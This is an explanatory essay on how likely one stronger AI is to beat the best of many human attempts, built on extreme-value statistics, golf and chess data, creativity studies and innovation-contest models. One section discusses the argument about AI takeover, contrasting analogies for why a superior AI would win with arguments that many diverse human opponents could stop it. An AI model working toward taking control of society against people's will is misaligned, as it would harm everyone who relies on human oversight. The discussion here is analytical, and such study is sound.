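# Can a more capable AI reliably beat the best of many human attempts?

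## The question and the comparisons it contains

In a contest where only the top entry counts, the strongest entrant can be the favourite against each rival and still be likely to lose. Suppose 10,000 equally able people each submit one entry, and their scores follow a bell curve that averages 50 points, with about two thirds of them between 40 and 60. A much stronger entrant, whose scores average 80 with the same spread, also submits one entry. It would beat any one of the others about 98 times in 100, but it would win the contest only roughly one time in five, because the best of the other 10,000 entries typically scores 88 or 89.

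The question is whether an AI that is more capable than any one person can reliably beat the best result from a very large number of people. The answer depends on how much more capable the AI is, how many people try, how much their approaches differ, and whether anyone can identify the best result in time to use it.

### Attempts and how they spread

An attempt is one try at a task, and its quality can be measured on some scale, such as a golf score or the error in a forecast. A person or an AI may make several attempts. The distribution of attempts is how often each level of quality occurs. Its centre is the average, and the usual measure of its width is the standard deviation (SD), which is ten points in the example above. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, about 68% of attempts fall within one SD of the average, and only about one in 740 is three SDs or more above it. This far upper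 region is called the tail, and the winners of large contests come from it.

Professional golf provides a human example. *PGA Tour Scores as a Gaussian Random Variable* (2008) found that scores on the PGA Tour, the main American professional circuit, fit a normal distribution reasonably well. In *Dominance, Intimidation, and 'Choking' on the PGA Tour*, Connolly and Rendleman (2008) used 64,364 rounds that 253 players completed between 1998 and 2001 to estimate each player's normal game, adjusted for the difficulty of the course on the day, and treated the remaining variation as luck. Tiger Woods, the dominant player of those years, had an SD of 2.46 strokes per round around his own norm, while his rival Phil Mickelson had an SD of 3.02. Mickelson could shoot rounds as low as Woods's best, but not as consistently.

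Two attempts are independent if knowing how lucky one was doesn't help you predict how lucky the other was. Golf rounds come fairly close to this, since only 20 to 23 of the 253 players showed a statistically significant tendency for good rounds to follow good rounds. Attempts from a common source are often much more alike. In *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026) asked people and language models (AI systems that produce text) to list ten words as different in meaning from one another as possible. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, put "microscope" in 70% of its lists. The most popular word among the human participants, "car", appeared in 1.4% of theirs. A hundred lists from GPT-4 therefore vary much less than lists from a hundred people.

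The last term, the best of N, is the highest quality among N attempts. It rises with N even if nobody gets any better. In the opening example, the best of 10 entries averages about 65 points, the best of 100 about 75, and the best of 10,000 reaches 88 or 89. Independence matters because if all 10,000 people had copied the same entry, the best would be no better than that entry.

### Four things "better than humans" can mean

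People who say that an AI is better than humans may have any of these opponents in mind:

- the average person
- the most able person, meaning the one whose attempts are best on average
- the best single attempt that anyone makes
- people working together

In the opening example, the first two comparisons are the same because all 10,000 entrants are equally able and average 50. The strong entrant averages 30 points more than the most able person in the field but still usually loses to the best attempt. An average lead compares the centres of the two score distributions, whereas the best of N human attempts depends on the upper tail of the human distribution and the number of attempts.

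Creativity studies have found a gap between beating the average person and beating the best. *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task* (Koivisto and Grassini, 2023) compared 256 people with three chatbots at thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects. The chatbots did better on average, partly because many of the human answers were poor, but the best human ideas matched or exceeded theirs. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues made a similar comparison on the word-list task with 100,000 people. Several models beat the human average, but the top half of the human responses, taken as a group, scored higher than any model. At its most favourable setting, GPT-4's average list beat 72% of the human ones, which would still leave about 2,800 people ahead in a field of 10,000.

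These results can understate or overstate the models' creativity, depending on the comparison. In the word-list study, the human "top half" and "top tenth" are the highest-scoring responses, so they include lucky lists as well as lists by able people, while each model's score is the mean of 500 responses. The study therefore compares the models' ordinary attempts with human attempts selected for being good. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026), a review of this literature, describes the opposite mismatch. When a model produces dozens of answers to a single prompt, the most original of them often beats the average human's, and the models' lead shrinks as researchers control more strictly for the number of answers. Much of this evidence also comes from GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and the word-list study included no model newer than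 June 2025. The evidence is therefore a poor guide to how creative current systems are, but it does show how much the result can depend on which responses are compared.

The difference between the most able person and the best attempt is probably the hardest to keep in mind, because in everyday speech the winner of a contest is the best. In golf, the difference can be measured. Across the 181 tournaments that Connolly and Rendleman studied, the winner beat his own normal game by an average of 9.64 strokes over the event. The only winner who played worse than his norm, and then only slightly, was Tiger Woods at the 1999 Walt Disney World Resort Classic. Had Woods played his normal game at every event he entered in 1998, he would have finished about eleventh on average and won nothing. In 1999 he would have averaged sixth place, with one win. Even in 2000, the best year of his career, he would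 have won only some of his events and finished in the top four in the rest. *What It Takes*, a later paper by Connolly and Rendleman, reports that almost everyone who finishes in the top 25 to 30 has played better than their own norm. A typical event starts with 156 players, so some of them are bound to have an unusually good week, and the most able player has to beat them to win.

Collaboration is a separate case, because a group can produce something that none of its members would have produced alone. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016), a short survey from a group that researches the future of AI, lists ways this happens: members divide the labour and specialise, teach one another, catch one another's mistakes, and average their estimates so that random errors cancel. Groups beat individuals in most of the seven studies it covers. In one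 from 1932, four-person groups solved far more reasoning problems than people working alone. On the problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer had rejected them. But groups were no better than individuals at making crossword puzzles, and groups of four did no better than pairs on "twenty questions" problems.

It is doubtful how far this applies to AI. According to AI Impacts, studies typically find that groups beat individuals of similar average intelligence, which leaves open how a group fares against one far stronger opponent. A few chess matches have tested this. In 2025 more than 143,000 people, choosing each move by vote, held the world's top-ranked player, Magnus Carlsen, to a draw, as TarjeiJS reported in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. They had five titled players as coaches and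 a busy discussion forum. They also nearly blundered on move five, when 35% voted for a move that would have lost a piece and the sound alternative won by only 700 votes. A year earlier the former world champion Viswanathan Anand had beaten a crowd of around 70,000 in a similar match, according to Paul, in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*.

A vote of this sort also differs greatly from taking the best of 143,000 suggestions, because the game followed the most popular move even if someone in the crowd had seen a better one. *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024) points out that writers often blur this distinction: some use "collective intelligence" for what a large crowd produces in an online contest or a crowdsourced science project, and then confuse that with the "wisdom of the crowd", which pools many people's judgements, often by simple averaging.

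### What "reliably" adds

An AI reliably beats the best human attempt if it has a high probability of doing so in each contest. Raising the AI's average score increases that probability, but the spread of its scores also matters. Suppose the strong entrant in the opening example improves until it averages 95, above the 88 or 89 that the best of 10,000 people usually reaches. If its scores still have an SD of ten points, it wins about 73% of the time. If it scores 95 every time, it wins about 97% of the time. When the AI's average is below the human best, variation helps it instead. An entrant that scored exactly 80 every time would practically never win, since 13 or 14 of the 10,000 people would normally score higher. The original entrant had a one in five chance only because it sometimes scored well above its average.

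Evidence from current AI systems suggests that more capable systems are not automatically more consistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents using software tools. The agents looked up information and worked with files in one set of tasks, dealt with airline customers in the other, and attempted every task five times. The researchers scored an agent's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the fraction of runs in which it succeeded, then averaged the scores over tasks. The score for a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest therefore scores 1, while an agent with an even chance on every task scores 0, although both succeed in half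 of their runs.

Agents that could do a task often failed when they tried it again. Over two years of releases, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability improved only a little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. An agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent, so consistency doesn't imply a high chance of winning, and none of these tasks set the agents against human competitors. Still, a higher success rate is weak evidence of how an agent will do on a particular occasion. Rabanser and colleagues remark that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant but unacceptable working alone.

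### Superintelligence and takeover

Definitions of advanced AI compare it with very different groups of people. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, grades systems against adults who have the relevant skill. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile, "Expert" at least the 90th and "Exceptional" at least the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms 100% of humans. In a field of 10,000, 100 people would still rank above a system at exactly the 99th percentile. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, defines superintelligence as AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities", without specifying which humans or how many.

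*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, gives the most demanding version. It uses "artificial general intelligence" for a system at roughly the level of the median person. A superintelligence must, at a minimum, reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A footnote defines the human result as the best such a group could achieve, whether through its best individual or a team of the ideal size. A superintelligence therefore beats both the best individual attempt and people working together by definition, and whether anyone will build one is a separate question.

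Much of the interest in this question comes from the argument about AI takeover, in which an AI system gains control of human society against people's will. One side infers from the AI's superior intelligence that it would win. AISafety.info, a site that introduces newcomers to AI risk, argues that humans would defeat the world's chimpanzees even if the chimpanzees banded together and matched us in number. It adds that someone playing chess against Carlsen cannot predict his moves but can safely predict that he will find better ones. Both comparisons have equal numbers on each side, with two groups in the first and two players in the second. Those who doubt that an AI would win point to the number and variety of people who would be trying to stop it, any one of whom might find something that works. They also point to the many separate steps that would all have to go right for the AI.

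## How good the best of many attempts is expected to be

In the opening example, the best of 10,000 entries scores 88 or 89 points on average, 3.85 SDs above the average entry. This figure comes from a short calculation that works for any number of independent attempts, whatever their distribution.

### The distribution of the best attempt

Let F(x) be the probability that a single attempt scores x or less. The best of N attempts scores x or less only if all of them do. If the attempts are independent, their probabilities multiply, so the best scores x or less with probability F(x)^N.

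In the opening example, a single entry has a 99.9968% chance of scoring below 90 points, which is four SDs above the average. Raising that chance to the power 10,000 gives a 73% chance that all 10,000 people score below 90, so there is a 27% chance that at least one reaches 90. The same calculation gives a 10% chance that the best score is below 85, and less than two chances in a million that it is below 80.

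The expected maximum is the average of this distribution. For the bell curve it has no simple exact formula, but the lecture notes *Gaussian Extreme Values* (Nobel, 2023) give a simple upper limit. Let M be the best of N attempts X₁ to X_N, measured from their average, let σ be their SD, and let s be any positive number.

1. The quantity e^(sM) is one of the N positive numbers e^(sX₁), …, e^(sX_N), so it cannot exceed their sum.
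2. For a bell curve, e^(sX) averages e^(s²σ²/2). The average of e^(sM) is therefore at most N × e^(s²σ²/2).
3. The exponential curve bends upwards, so e raised to the average of sM is no larger than the average of e^(sM).
4. Taking logarithms and dividing by s, the average of M is at most (ln N)/s + sσ²/2.
5. The limit is tightest at s = √(2 ln N)/σ, where the two terms are equal and add up to σ√(2 ln N).

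Step 1 counts every attempt when only the best one matters, so the result is a true upper limit but a poor estimate. People often use it as an estimate anyway. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions for the Mean*, compared it with exact values and urged statisticians to stop using it this way "unless n is fantastically large". They suggest instead using the score that a single attempt exceeds with probability 0.56/N. (The 0.56 is e^(−γ), where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577.) This estimate is within 0.03 SD of the exact value for 50 attempts and matches it to two decimal places for 100 million.

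The table gives the expected best for normally distributed attempts, using their approximation for the last row.

| Number of attempts | Expected best, in SDs above average | Same, on the opening example's scale | Square-root formula, in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 65 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 75 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 82 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 89 | 4.29 |
| 1 million | 4.86 | 99 | 5.26 |
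| 1 billion | 6.09 | 111 | 6.44 |
| 8 billion | 6.42 | 114 | 6.75 |

In the last row, the square-root formula overestimates the expected best by a third of an SD, which has the same effect as adding some 70 billion people to the human side. It would take about 78 billion people to bring the expected best up to 6.75.

The expected best grows very slowly with the number of attempts. Going from 10 attempts to 100 adds almost a full SD, while going from 100 million to a billion adds less than 0.4. Raising the expected best of eight billion people by one SD would take about nine trillion people. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) fits the expected best of 2 to 100 million attempts with the formula (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)⁴, where N is the number of attempts. It also approximates the SD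 of the best attempt, which falls from about 0.43 of a single attempt's SD for 100 attempts to 0.25 for a million. The quality of the best attempt in a very large independent field is therefore quite predictable.

Chess offers a rough check on this arithmetic. *Chess databases as a research vehicle in psychology* uses a German database that lists 123,358 men and 7,789 women. If both groups had the same bell curve of playing strength, the best man would still be about 0.6 SD above the best woman on average, because there are more men. According to *Gender differences in SCRABBLE performance and associated engagement in purposeful practice activities*, Charness and Gerchak had earlier proposed this kind of explanation, arguing that the top ten from a group of 100 million will outscore the top ten from an equally able group of 50,000.

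*Why are (the best) women so good at chess?* (2009) tested the idea on the 100 best German players of each sex and found that the difference in how many men and women play would account for 96% of the gap between them. National Geographic's *Why are there so few female chess grandmasters?* reports that the top three women did much better than the study's model predicted, while the men did slightly but consistently better than predicted from about 3rd to 73rd place.

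### Three kinds of tail

All the figures in the table assume a bell curve. With other distributions the best can grow much faster, or hardly at all. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, which several mathematicians developed between 1927 and 1943, narrows down the possibilities. Take the best of N independent attempts, subtract one number and divide by another, choosing both for each N so that the result stays on a steady scale as N grows. If its distribution then settles into a fixed shape, that shape must belong to one of three families, given here as the probability that the rescaled best is no higher than u:

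- Gumbel, exp(−e^(−u)), for thin tails, which fall away faster than any power of the score
- Fréchet, exp(−u^(−α)) for positive u, for heavy tails, where the chance of exceeding a score x falls like x^(−α)
- Weibull, exp(−(−u)^α) for negative u, for scores with a ceiling

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the shape settles. *Posted Pricing and Competition in Large Markets* (2025) mentions an exception, which amounts to a distribution where the chance of exceeding x is exp(−x − sin x). The sine term keeps the tail oscillating, however large x gets.

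Golf scores are close to a bell curve, so they would fall in the Gumbel family. The exponential distribution is also in that family, and its algebra is easier. A single attempt exceeds x with probability e^(−x), and the average attempt scores 1. The best of N attempts is below ln N + u with probability (1 − e^(−u)/N)^N, which approaches the Gumbel formula as N grows. The best therefore averages about ln N + 0.58, or 7.5 for 1,000 attempts and 14.4 for a million. Each tenfold increase in attempts raises this average by about 2.3.

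The Gumbel formula is only roughly accurate for normally distributed numbers. Hansen (2020), in *The Three Extreme Value Distributions*, simulated ten million groups of 100 such numbers and ten million groups of 1,000, and compared the largest number in each group with the formula. The mismatch was smaller at 1,000 than at 100, but still visible. There is little reason to use the formula, since F(x)^N gives the exact answer.

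A new book's earnings could belong to the Fréchet family. Suppose every book earns at least one unit and the chance of earning more than x units is x^(−3), an example Hansen also works through. Doubling the target cuts the chance of reaching it to an eighth. The best of N books earns N^(1/3) times a random factor that averages 1.35. One book averages 1.5 units, the best of 1,000 about 13.5, the best of a million 135 and the best of eight billion 2,700. The best of a million is about 155 SDs above the average, compared with 4.9 for a bell curve.

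Hansen's example for the Weibull family, which covers scores with an upper limit, can be adapted to an exam marked out of 100. Suppose a candidate's chance of scoring within a fraction g of the perfect score is g³. The average candidate then scores 25, while the best of 1,000 is expected to score about 91 and the best of a million about 99. Each thousandfold increase in candidates cuts the expected gap between the best score and 100 to about a tenth. On a real exam marked in whole points, somebody would score exactly 100 once there were enough candidates. More candidates could not raise the best score after that, and an AI could only tie.

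The value of an extra attempt therefore depends heavily on the tail of the distribution. In *An Extreme-Value Model of Concept Testing*, Dahan and Mendelson (2001) applied extreme-value theory to companies that test several product designs and develop the most profitable one. In their model, the best number of designs to test depends on the shape of the profit distribution's tail and on how widely profits vary relative to the cost of a test.

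The family also depends on the scale used to measure quality. If earnings have a Fréchet tail, their logarithm has an exponential tail and belongs to the Gumbel family, even though the highest earner is the same person on both scales. Saying that an AI is "five SDs better than people" therefore means little without the scale and the shape of the human distribution on it.

### Which tail human performance has

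Personnel psychologists have argued for more than a decade about whether performance follows a bell curve. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, challenged the usual assumption that it does. They gathered 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and compared how well each sample fitted a normal distribution and a Pareto distribution, which is a power law of the Fréchet type.

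For researchers, the study counted articles published from 2000 to mid-2009 in the five leading journals of each of 54 fields. The Pareto distribution fitted better than a bell curve in every field. Among 25,006 authors in agriculture, a bell curve predicted about 35 with ten or more articles, but there were 460. Among 3,313 Grammy nominees, it predicted five with more than ten nominations, but there were 64. For politicians, the Pareto distribution fitted better in only 31 of 42 samples.

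These comparisons show that the bell curve is wrong for such counts, but it was always unlikely to fit them. The agriculture sample includes only people with at least one article, and they averaged 1.91 articles with an SD of 2.54. A bell curve with that mean and SD would put more than a third of them below one article.

Beck, Beatty and Sackett replied along these lines in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (2014). They argued that conclusions about the distribution of performance require measures that meet seven conditions, such as covering the full range of performers, combining many behaviours, applying to a limited period and comparing people in similar jobs. Using data from workplaces, laboratories, athletics and computer simulations, they showed cases in which breaking one or more conditions produced a highly skewed distribution, while measures that came closer to meeting all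 seven fitted a bell curve better. They concluded that large departures from a bell curve are in many cases an artifact of measurement. A career total of Grammy nominations fails at least two of the conditions, because it has no fixed period and leaves out every musician without a nomination.

Aguinis later revised his own power-law claim. *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, 2017) compared seven distributions instead of two, using 229 samples with about 625,000 people. In 75% of the samples, the data were probably best described by an exponential tail, meaning either an exponential distribution or a power law with an exponential cutoff. Such tails belong to the Gumbel family, but they still allow much more extreme results than a bell curve does. With a purely exponential distribution, the best of eight billion attempts would be about 22 SDs above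 the average.

All this evidence is about accumulated output, but the best of N depends on the quality of single attempts. *How much does performance differ between people*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that the top 1% of authors on the *New York Times* bestseller list stay there more than 25 times longer than the list's median author. One reader replied that such an author is probably only a little more talented, or has a slightly better marketing team, in a market where the winner takes most of the sales. Another pointed out that some distributions are more heavy-tailed than others. In a lognormal distribution, whose logarithm follows a bell curve, the top 1% of people can account for anything from about 1% of the total to more than 9%, depending on the spread.

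A bell curve is probably a fair starting point for repeated attempts at a well-defined task such as a round of golf, but it is much less safe for the value of an invention or a business idea. Even for golf, the data don't reach the extremes that matter for eight billion attempts. Among the 64,364 rounds that Connolly and Rendleman analysed, a bell curve predicts only about two that are four or more SDs better than the player's norm, so no sample of that size could show whether the curve still holds at six SDs. The 6.4 SDs in the table is therefore an extrapolation, and a slightly heavier tail would raise it considerably.

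### When attempts resemble one another

People who attempt the same task have often read the same books, learned the same methods and accepted the same mistaken assumptions. Correlation measures how strongly two attempts move together, from 0 for independent attempts to 1 for copies. Suppose every pair of attempts has the same correlation r. For normally distributed attempts with an SD of 1, each one is then the sum of a shared part and an individual part:

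X = √r × Z₀ + √(1 − r) × Z

Here Z₀ is the same for all attempts, while each attempt has its own independent Z. Both have an average of 0 and an SD of 1. Z₀ raises or lowers all attempts equally, so the best attempt is the one with the highest Z. Its score is √r × Z₀ plus √(1 − r) times that Z. Since Z₀ averages zero, the expected maximum is √(1 − r) times what it would be for independent attempts. With r = 0.5, the expected maximum for eight billion attempts falls from 6.4 SDs to about 4.5.

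The effective number of attempts expresses the same loss as a number of people. It is the number of independent attempts that would have the same expected best. Inverting the approximation from DasGupta and colleagues gives this number as 0.56 divided by the probability that a single attempt beats the expected best. The table shows the effective number for eight billion attempts, with the last two rows adjusted because the approximation is less accurate for small numbers.

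| Correlation between every pair | Expected best, in SDs | Effective number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 | 8 billion |
| 0.2 | 5.7 | about 120 million |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | about 200,000 |
| 0.8 | 2.9 | about 300 |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | about 30 |

The effective number of attempts gives the right average for the best result but not the right spread. The best of eight billion independent attempts would vary by only about 0.2 SD from one occasion to the next. With r = 0.5, it varies by about 0.7 SD, because everyone shares the same good or bad luck. Eight billion participants are little help if they all misunderstand a problem in the same way.

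This discount is easy to apply twice by mistake. The SD in the formula covers all the variation in attempts, including the shared part, which changes from one task to the next. Within a single contest the shared part is the same for every entry, so the SD among entries reflects only their individual parts and is already smaller by the factor √(1 − r). The ten points in the opening example were the spread among entries to one contest, so the figure of 88 or 89 needs no further correction for a shared part of this kind.

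Equal correlation between all pairs is also a special case, and one that sharply lowers the expected best. If the eight billion people instead fall into independent groups of 100, with everyone in a group producing the same answer, the effective number is 80 million and the expected best is 5.7 SDs. This grouping lowers the expected best less than a correlation of 0.5 across all of humanity does, even though answers within each group are identical.

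Heiny, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications*, study a model that fits a situation in which n people form every possible pair and each pair makes one attempt. Two attempts have correlation r if the pairs share a member, and are independent otherwise; r cannot exceed 0.5. They prove that, for very large n and any fixed r below 0.5, the best attempt behaves as if all the attempts were independent. Earlier proofs had stopped at r = 1/3. The result holds because each attempt is correlated with only a tiny fraction of the others, which leaves many unrelated attempts that could produce an exceptional one. For the human side, it therefore matters most whether everyone shares a blind spot or only particular schools and teams have it.

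Under a bell curve, people who deliberately tried different things could do only slightly better than independent attempts, unless the new approaches also made individual attempts better or more variable. Nobel notes that the upper limit of σ√(2 ln N) holds for every kind of dependence between attempts, and DasGupta and colleagues quote a tighter result for the arrangement that makes the expected best as high as possible. For eight billion attempts, this tighter result is about 6.48 SDs, compared with 6.42 for independent attempts. Diversity helps mainly by removing the correlation that people's attempts would otherwise have.

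### How many people actually try

The figure for eight billion also assumes that everyone on Earth makes an attempt. Even popular activities attract far fewer people. The German chess database contains about 131,000 players, in a country of more than 80 million people. Specialised work involves fewer still. Over nine and a half years, O'Boyle and Aguinis found 3,972 authors in the five leading mathematics journals, 3,597 in those for computer science and 5,021 in those for robotics. Only some of them would have worked on any particular problem.

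If 4,000 people chosen at random from the world's population made one independent attempt each, the expected best would be about 3.6 SDs above the human average. Mathematicians are not a random sample, however. If the 4,000 who try are exactly those who would have done best, their best attempt will be as good as if everyone in the world had tried. The real situation is somewhere between these cases, since training and interest draw many able people into a field, but others never get the chance to enter it. A field's average attempt is also well above the human average, so an AI's advantage over the people who compete is smaller than its advantage over people in general.

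One person can also raise N by trying many times. Those attempts draw on the same knowledge and habits, so a hundred tries by one person usually vary less than single tries by a hundred equally able people. Attempts by copies of one AI model have a similar problem.

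## How likely one stronger agent is to beat the best of many

An AI has roughly an even chance of winning if its average attempt is as good as the expected best of the human attempts. How much better it must be to win reliably depends on how much luck affects each attempt, both the AI's and the humans'. Economists who study innovation contests have worked out much of the mathematics, because companies that run these contests need to know how much they gain from more capable entrants and how much from a larger number of them.

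### Ability, effort and chance

Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, modelled a contest in which a company posts a research problem and pays whoever sends in the best solution. Such a company is better off with one outstanding idea and 100 bad ones than with 101 good ones. In the model, the quality of a solution is a sum:

quality = expertise + return on effort + chance

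Expertise is what the entrant already knows about the problem. The return on effort is the predictable gain from work such as a thorough patent search, and each extra hour adds less than the one before. Chance is a random amount drawn from a Gumbel distribution, a thin-tailed distribution that the best of many attempts can follow. An entrant who runs several experiments draws a new random amount each time and submits the best result.

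The full sum is hard to analyse, so Terwiesch and Xu studied three simpler kinds of project:

- Expertise-based projects, such as adapting a manufacturing process to a new site, involve no chance. Entrants differ in expertise and decide how much effort to make.
- Ideation projects, such as designing a new kind of ring binder, depend on effort and on the company's taste, which nobody outside it can predict. All entrants are equally able, and each submits one idea.
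- Trial-and-error projects, such as finding a pill that reduces grey hair, depend only on experiments. Nobody can tell how well something works before trying it, and one experiment teaches nothing about the next. Dahan and Mendelson's model of companies testing product designs has the same form.

In a trial-and-error project, it makes no difference who runs the experiments. A company can expect the same best result from two people who run four and six experiments as from one person who runs ten. The expected best result rises with the logarithm of the total number of experiments, so each doubling of that number adds the same amount. Extra entrants help in an ideation project for a similar reason, because each adds one more guess at what the company will like.

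Extra entrants help in an expertise-based project only if one of them is more able than everyone who has already entered. An AI that was slightly more able than every person, and made the same effort, would win such a project against any number of people. In a project where luck varies widely, the same small advantage in ability would barely improve its chances.

### The exchange rate between ability and numbers

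If luck follows a Gumbel distribution, a short formula covers the cases between these extremes. Let b be the scale of the distribution, so the standard deviation of an attempt is about 1.28b. Let a be the AI's advantage, and set the most common human score to zero.

1. One human attempt scores x or less with probability exp(−e^(−x/b)).
2. All N human attempts score x or less with probability exp(−N × e^(−x/b)).
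3. The AI's attempts have the same distribution as a person's, moved up by a. Its attempt therefore scores x or less with probability exp(−e^(−(x−a)/b)), which equals exp(−A × e^(−x/b)) if A stands for e^(a/b).
4. The expressions in steps 2 and 3 differ only in having N or A in front. One attempt by the AI is therefore exactly as good as the best of A human attempts.
5. The contest is equivalent to one between A + N equally good attempts, of which A belong to the AI. Each has the same chance of being the best, so the AI wins with probability A/(A + N). Integration gives the same answer when A is not a whole number.

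The advantage is thus equivalent to A ordinary attempts. Every extra 0.69b of advantage doubles A, and every extra 2.3b (1.8 SDs) multiplies it by ten. The AI has an even chance of winning when A equals N, which requires an advantage of b ln N. For a 99% chance, A must be 99 times N, which requires another 4.6b of advantage however many people compete.

| Number of human attempts | Advantage for an even chance, in SDs | Advantage for a 99% chance, in SDs |
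|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| 10,000 | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| 1 million | 10.8 | 14.4 |
| 8 billion | 17.8 | 21.4 |

These advantages are much larger than those needed under a bell curve, because the Gumbel distribution has a heavier upper tail. In the contest with 10,000 entrants whose scores follow a bell curve, the strong entrant's lead of three SDs gave it a one in five chance of winning. With Gumbel-distributed luck of the same SD, that lead is equivalent to making about 47 ordinary attempts, and the chance falls to about one in 200. Yet in both cases the strong entrant beats any single rival about 98 times in 100. An AI's record in one-to-one comparisons is therefore a poor guide to how it would do against a crowd.

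The formula also works when people differ in ability. A competitor with advantage a has weight e^(a/b), and each competitor's chance of winning is its weight divided by the total weight of the field (Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang, 2024, *Tournaments with a Standard*). An expert who is 3b better than an ordinary person counts as about 20 ordinary people. A field of 10,000 ordinary people and 1,000 such experts is therefore equivalent to about 30,000 ordinary people, and the experts account for two thirds of that total.

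*Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* (Fullerton and McAfee, 1996) derives the same kind of formula for any continuous distribution. In its model, each firm chooses how much research to do, which amounts to choosing how many ideas to draw from a common pool, and enters its best one. Each idea drawn is equally likely to be the best, so a firm's chance of winning is the number of ideas it draws divided by the total drawn by all firms.

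Only step 3 depends on using the Gumbel distribution, for which moving the whole curve up by a has the same effect as multiplying the number of attempts by A. With a bell curve, the number of attempts that a given advantage is worth depends on how many people the AI faces.

Beating everyone may also not be enough if the winner has to meet a minimum standard. In a 2004 race for driverless vehicles held by the US defence research agency DARPA, the best vehicle covered 7.32 miles of a 142-mile course. Drugov and colleagues account for a minimum standard ρ by multiplying A/(A + N) by 1 − F(ρ)^(A + N), the chance that at least one of the A + N attempts reaches it. Suppose an AI facing eight billion people has a 99% chance of producing the best attempt, but an ordinary attempt meets the standard only once in a trillion. The AI's chance of both winning and meeting the standard is then about 55%.

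### Why more entrants can mean fewer attempts each

N in these formulas is the number of attempts, which may grow much more slowly than the number of people. In a trial-and-error project, entrants pay for their own experiments and only one wins the prize. Suppose the prize equals the cost of 1,000 experiments. In Terwiesch and Xu's solution, two entrants would run 250 experiments each, ten would run 90 each, and 100 would run about ten each. The total rises from 500 to 900 to 990, but stays below 1,000 however many people enter.

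Ryvkin and Drugov (2020), in *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments*, give the usual intuition for this. When many hard-working people of equal ability compete, the winner needs a lot of luck. Each new competitor makes it more likely that someone else will be luckier, which should discourage everyone from trying hard.

Some highly expert entrants can work harder when the field is larger. Terwiesch and Xu's analysis of expertise-based projects implied that every entrant makes less effort as the field grows, but Körpeoğlu and Cho found mistakes in that analysis in *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*. A larger field lowers each entrant's chance of winning, but it also raises the expected quality of the runner-up, so someone with a good chance of winning has to do more to stay ahead. In the corrected model, this extra effort makes the best human result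 better than the original analysis suggested.

A strong entry that everyone can see may stop others from competing. Fullerton and McAfee considered firms that already hold ideas of known quality and can pay to look for better ones. If the prize is worth 1,000 times the cost of one more idea, no firm will pay for another once a new idea has less than about a one in 1,000 chance of beating the best existing one. An AI that published its attempt first could therefore face far fewer human attempts than one that kept its attempt secret until the end.

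All these results assume that people compete for a prize and weigh it against the effort and expense of competing. Someone who enjoys the problem, or who would suffer badly if the AI won, might keep trying at odds that would deter a firm.

### Eight billion attempts on a bell curve

If human attempts follow a bell curve, the chance of winning depends strongly on how much the AI's attempts vary. In the simplest case, the AI always scores exactly *a* SDs above the human average. It wins if all N people score lower, which happens with probability F(*a*)^N.

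To have a 99% chance of beating the best of eight billion independent human attempts, an AI must be good enough that each person has at most about a 1.26 in a trillion chance of beating it. On a bell curve, that puts the AI 7.0 SDs above the human average. This is less than 0.6 SD above the expected human best of 6.4 SDs, and such a small margin is enough because the best of so many attempts hardly varies from one occasion to the next.

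When the AI's score varies too, its win probability is the average of F(x)^N over all the scores x that it might get. A close approximation is

win probability ≈ Φ((a − m)/√(s² + v²))

where m is the expected best human attempt, v is the SD of that best attempt and s is the SD of the AI's attempts. Φ(z) is the probability that a bell-curve variable is less than z SDs above its average. For eight billion people, m is 6.42 and v is about 0.2. An AI that varies as much as a person has s = 1, and it needs an advantage of about 8.8 SDs for a 99% chance.

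| AI's advantage, in SDs | Chance of winning if the AI never varies | Chance of winning if it varies as much as a person |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | practically 0 | 8% |
| 6 | 0.04% | 34% |
| 6.4 | 54% | 49% |
| 7 | 99% | 72% |
| 8 | over 99.99% | 94% |
| 9 | over 99.99% | 99.4% |

An AI with a seven-SD advantage would lose one contest in 100, instead of more than one in four, if its performance stopped varying. To improve as much through ability alone, it would need another 1.8 SDs. Halving its variation would lower the advantage it needs for a 99% chance of winning from 8.8 to about 7.7 SDs.

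An AI that always scored 8.8 SDs above the human average would have a 99% chance of beating the best of about 15 quadrillion people, nearly two million times the world's population. An AI with the same average whose scores varied as much as a person's would have that chance against only the world's population, because it would need 1.8 SDs of its lead to make up for its own low scores.

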